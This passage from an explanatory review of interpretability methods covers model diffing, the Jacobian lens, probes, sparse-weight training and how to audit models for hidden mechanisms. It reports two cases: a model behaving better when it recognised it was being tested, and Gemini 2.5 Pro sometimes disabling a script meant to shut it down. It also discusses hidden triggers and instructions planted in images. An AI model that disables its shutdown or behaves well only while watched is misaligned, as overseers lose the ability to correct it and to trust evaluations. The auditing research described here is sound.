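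Both models tended to follow the text, but ablating the text circuit changed this. On questions about numbers, the share of Ultravox's answers that matched the recording rose from 18% to 95%. This is good evidence that the model still had the information from the recording. The researchers also conclude that the text circuit suppresses that information, but the result could occur without suppression. The model had only two answers to choose from, so removing the evidence for one would favour the other.

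These recordings were short synthetic sentences, so the study doesn't show what happens with an hour of speech. Findings from single images may not extend to several images either. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, gave GLM-5.2 vision by training a small adapter between it and a vision encoder, using only single images. Access to the images raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on single-image tasks but by only 1.8 points on multi-image tasks.

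### Comparing features before and after training on images

Model diffing reduces the number of features to label by comparing two related models and examining only what changed. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find which features of a language model change when developers train it to accept images.

The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder for the original language model and continued training it on activations from the vision-language version. Each feature should therefore keep its number, which makes the two sets of features easy to compare. They used activations only from text tokens. Including visual tokens moved the features much further in the early layers, because the two kinds of token start out in different parts of the activation space.

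For each feature, they calculated the cosine between its old direction and its new one. They kept the features that had cosines in the lowest quarter and were active when the model answered questions about images. This left 5 to 20% of the features, depending on the model. Because the cosine cut-off is relative, a quarter of the features would pass it even if training on images had changed very little.

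Next, they compared how often each feature was active on questions about spatial relations and on general questions. A feature had to be active on at least 5 percentage points more of the tokens, with odds at least three times as high. Suppose that a feature is active on 10% of tokens in spatial questions and 3% in general ones. The difference is 7 points and the odds ratio is

$$\frac{0.10/0.90}{0.03/0.97} \approx 3.6$$

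so the feature passes. Another feature might be active on 1% and 0.1% of tokens. Its odds ratio is about 10, but the difference is only 0.9 points, so the method discards it. This is sensible for finding features that are common in spatial questions, but it would miss one that responds to a rare trigger.

Finally, the researchers replaced the questions with neutral ones, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", to remove features that responded to words like "left". In LLaVA-MORE, these steps reduced about a million features to 711.

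The researchers then removed one feature's direction at a time from the text positions in every layer. For the features with the largest effects, accuracy on spatial questions fell by 6 to 31%, while accuracy on general image questions changed by at most 1.5%. They tested each feature on the kinds of examples that activated it most, so the effect on a random spatial question would probably be smaller.

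Model diffing can find features that changed during training on images and affect a chosen task, but it doesn't show how those features work together. It also leaves out the vision encoder, the visual tokens and any text feature that the model now uses for images but whose direction didn't change.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids labelling features because it describes activations with words from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the method. It identifies which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

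The logit lens scores an early activation with the model's final output matrix, which assumes that early and late layers represent concepts in the same way. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers, and that the output matrix scores "table" by the first and "banana" by the second. In an early layer, however, the model stores "banana" in the first number, and the later layers swap the two:

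$$h = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The logit lens returns "table" for *h*. Applying *J* first gives the right answer, "banana".

In a real model, *J* is a Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that describes how a small change in an activation affects the final layer. It differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts and over positions in the text:

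$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Here *t* is the position of the activation, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and *W_U* is the output matrix. The average is meant to separate an activation's general effect on the model's output from how the model uses it in one prompt. Researchers compute one matrix per layer and can then apply it to any prompt. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of the overhead of running the method, found that monitoring a small set of words while the model generates text adds almost no overhead.

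The averaging can also hide effects. Suppose a direction represents "this object is the wrong colour". It might make "no" more likely when someone asks whether a banana looks normal and "yes" more likely when someone asks whether anything is odd. These effects could cancel out when averaged over both questions, and neither word would rank highly.

The basic lens also works only for single-token concepts, and most of the model's features lie outside the set of directions it identifies. In roughly the first third of the layers, its results are mostly noise. Even when the lens gives clear words, it shows which concepts are available at a given point, not how the model computed them. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls it limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

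Nanda also replicated some of the findings on an open model, according to the outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *J-Lens*, a post about GPT-2, reports a failed replication.

*R-Lens* (2026), one of two refinements meant to make the results clearer, treats some of the non-linear parts of the network as constants when it calculates the slopes, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", it found "Japan" at layer 2, while the original lens did not find it until layer 14. R-Lens was tested only on text, where it made no difference in the smallest models but helped more as models grew.

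Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, add another step because some positions in a text produce very noisy slopes. They sort the activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each and learn how much weight to give it. In practice, this mostly discards clusters that give poor results. In a vision-language model, it might discard clusters of visual tokens if their results looked noisy.

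### Using the lens on images

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted the Jacobian lens to vision-language models. Visual tokens would dominate an ordinary average. For example, they make up about 90% of a prompt with 256 visual tokens, 20 text tokens and 10 formatting tokens. Huang and Wang therefore average each kind separately and weight the three averages equally. They also measure effects only at text positions, since the model produces no words at image positions.

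At first, words such as "photo" and "image" ranked highest for almost every picture. The researchers removed them by subtracting the average activation over a set of ordinary photographs. The results then show how a picture differs from the average photograph, so they leave out anything common to all the photographs.

They also found that one word often isn't enough to describe a visual concept. In their example, an activation for a bicycle also points towards "bike", "road" and "riders". They suggest this happens because a picture, unlike a sentence, doesn't contain the word "bicycle". For a picture of the Canadian flag, "maple" ranked only 116th among the words, so someone who read only the top ten would have missed it, even though its direction was among the five most important for reconstructing the activation.

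A second version of this lens works on the vision encoder, which the circuits and attribution graphs for Gemma leave out. The researchers also tested whether the model uses the concepts they found. For example, they replaced the "Canada" part of an activation with an "Australia" part and checked whether the model named Canberra as the capital instead of Ottawa. These swaps could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning, and generally had more effect when they included more of the words associated with each concept.

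Lee, O'Neill and colleagues applied a Jacobian lens to GLM-5.2 and compared it with the logit lens on a picture of a dog on grass. The patches showing the dog matched "dog" by layer 12 of 78 with the Jacobian lens, but began to match it only in the middle layers with the logit lens. The researchers conclude that the encoder and adapter deliver already formed concepts, which the language model only translates into its own vocabulary.

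The comparison shows how much the choice of lens can matter. For instance, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to argue that temporal concepts appear in later layers than spatial ones, but a Jacobian lens might give different layers. Conclusions about where the computation happens are less certain, because the Jacobian includes an approximation of everything the later layers do. If the lens finds "dog" at layer 12, the concept may still be incomplete at that layer.

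To support their conclusion, the researchers trained a linear probe on the adapter's output. The probe separated the object from the background with an AUC of 0.96, and using the language model's layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. But distinguishing an object from its background is easier than recognising a dog.

Probes are the simplest of these methods. They need labelled examples of the property to detect, but no features, feature labels or graphs. Linear probes have generally matched or beaten probes based on sparse autoencoders. A probe shows whether researchers can extract information from an activation, but not whether the model uses it. Probes also can't find a property that nobody thought to look for.

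### Training models with sparse weights

All these methods analyze an existing model in less detail. Another option is to train a model with simpler circuits from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few parts of the residual stream, which made the model less likely to spread one concept across many parts.

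For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit in the models that could do the task when they replaced all other activations with their averages. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, which determines whether the model closes a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark, had only 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing the circuits severely harmed performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

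Researchers also used one explanation to predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, a model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If each open bracket gives a signal of 1, a nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, while a simple list of the same length with one has 0.1. If the nested list has 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so it looks less nested than the short simple list. The researchers predicted that long lists would confuse the model, and they were right. Long lists also confused ordinary models of similar ability.

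Among models of the same total size, the sparser ones had simpler circuits but predicted code less well. Increasing model size improved both simplicity and prediction, but the researchers could not yet go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the leading models. They examined three circuits by hand, and each took a researcher about a day to understand.

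They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. This might help explain existing models, but the results are preliminary, and an explanation of the sparse model would still have to be checked on the original. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in sparse models have a meaning people can describe, unlike those in ordinary models. Both studies used only code and text. Sparse training might be harder for images if recognising an object requires combining many weak signals, but neither study tested this.

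### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It would instead work on problems directly relevant to the safety of advanced AI, choosing those its researchers were best placed to solve.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) attributes Google DeepMind's decision partly to the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team tried to make the autoencoders more accurate without knowing how much accuracy they needed or what it would let them do. They learned more from practical tests, such as whether the features made better probes. They now want researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for a real safety goal, and to try simple methods first.

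One of their examples comes from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team was already using interpretability to help audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to trace a circuit, and sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simpler direction.

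In another case, Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team stated clearly in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team argues that researchers should prefer methods that can help soon, since AI might advance quickly.

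One reply to the post argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding a practical payoff steers researchers away from important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that work will survive by doing well on benchmarks, whether or not it leads to understanding.

Other researchers think automated research will make detailed understanding feasible. Much of the work of tracing a circuit takes skill, but AI models can already do part of it. GPT-5 mini grouped the features of a graph for less than a dollar, and AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's study. If individual neurons are as readable as that study suggests, agents could start from the model's own neurons without first training a replacement model. Thousands of agents could also manage a day's work per circuit much more easily than a team of ten people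 could.

Automation with agents is a good way to reduce the work of labelling, but it is less convincing as a way to check the results. Agents that produce thousands of explanations need a test that rejects the wrong ones, and current faithfulness scores sometimes rank a worse circuit above a better one. Agents that search harder for high scores could find more circuits that are ranked too highly. Automation would therefore help most where agents can check an explanation's predictions on new inputs, which is also the kind of evidence that Google DeepMind's team wants.

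### Matching the method to the question

The least detailed method that can answer a question is usually the best one to try first, because it leaves more time and computing power for testing the answer.

| Question | Method to try first | When to use more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model get this picture wrong? | Edit the picture and reword the question | Several explanations still fit, or the repair has to be made inside the model |
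| Does the model's activation contain a known property? | Linear probe | It matters whether the model uses the property |
| Does the model have a hidden mechanism for some behaviour? | Probes, a Jacobian lens and model diffing, to look for signs of one | Finding nothing is not enough, and the claim is that no such mechanism exists |

Suppose a model counts two bananas in a photograph of three. Cropping the photograph may be enough to show that one banana was too small for the encoder. If cropping doesn't explain the error, a probe on the visual tokens can test whether information about the third banana reaches the decoder. Patching from a matched picture can then show where the information goes, and an attribution graph is worth computing only if the exact route matters. The explanation only has to cover one error, so it needs few prompts.

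To train a probe to detect a known property, such as a written instruction in a picture to ignore the user, researchers need labelled pictures with and without that property. They should test the probe on unfamiliar kinds of picture and compare it with a classifier given only the picture or only the model's output. They need a circuit only if they also want to know how the property affects the model's answer.

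Ruling out a hidden mechanism is much harder because one example can prove that a mechanism exists, but no single example can prove that it doesn't. Suppose that a model behaves badly on a share *p* of prompts. The chance of seeing no bad behaviour on *n* random prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this chance to be no more than 5%, *n* has to be about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To be reasonably sure that the behaviour occurs on fewer than one prompt in 10,000, researchers would need to test about 30,000 prompts and find no cases. At 20 minutes per graph, as for Gemma-3-4B, tracing them all would take 10,000 GPU-hours, not including the time to label features. The result would apply only to prompts like the ones tested. If the trigger is a particular sticker that appears in none of the pictures, testing even a million such prompts would not reveal the behaviour.

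A complete account of the mechanism could in principle avoid this problem by showing that no input can produce the behaviour. But the account would have to leave nothing out, because the mechanism might lie in an error node, the vision encoder or the attention weights that the graph treats as fixed. It might also involve a concept with no single word for the Jacobian lens to return, or a feature too rare to pass the thresholds for model diffing. Without examples, researchers can't train a probe to find it.

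In the *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Researchers can still show narrower things, such as that a particular sticker doesn't change the model's answers on a large set of photographs, or that a behaviour stops when they ablate a particular set of heads. Neither result shows that a different sticker would be harmless.
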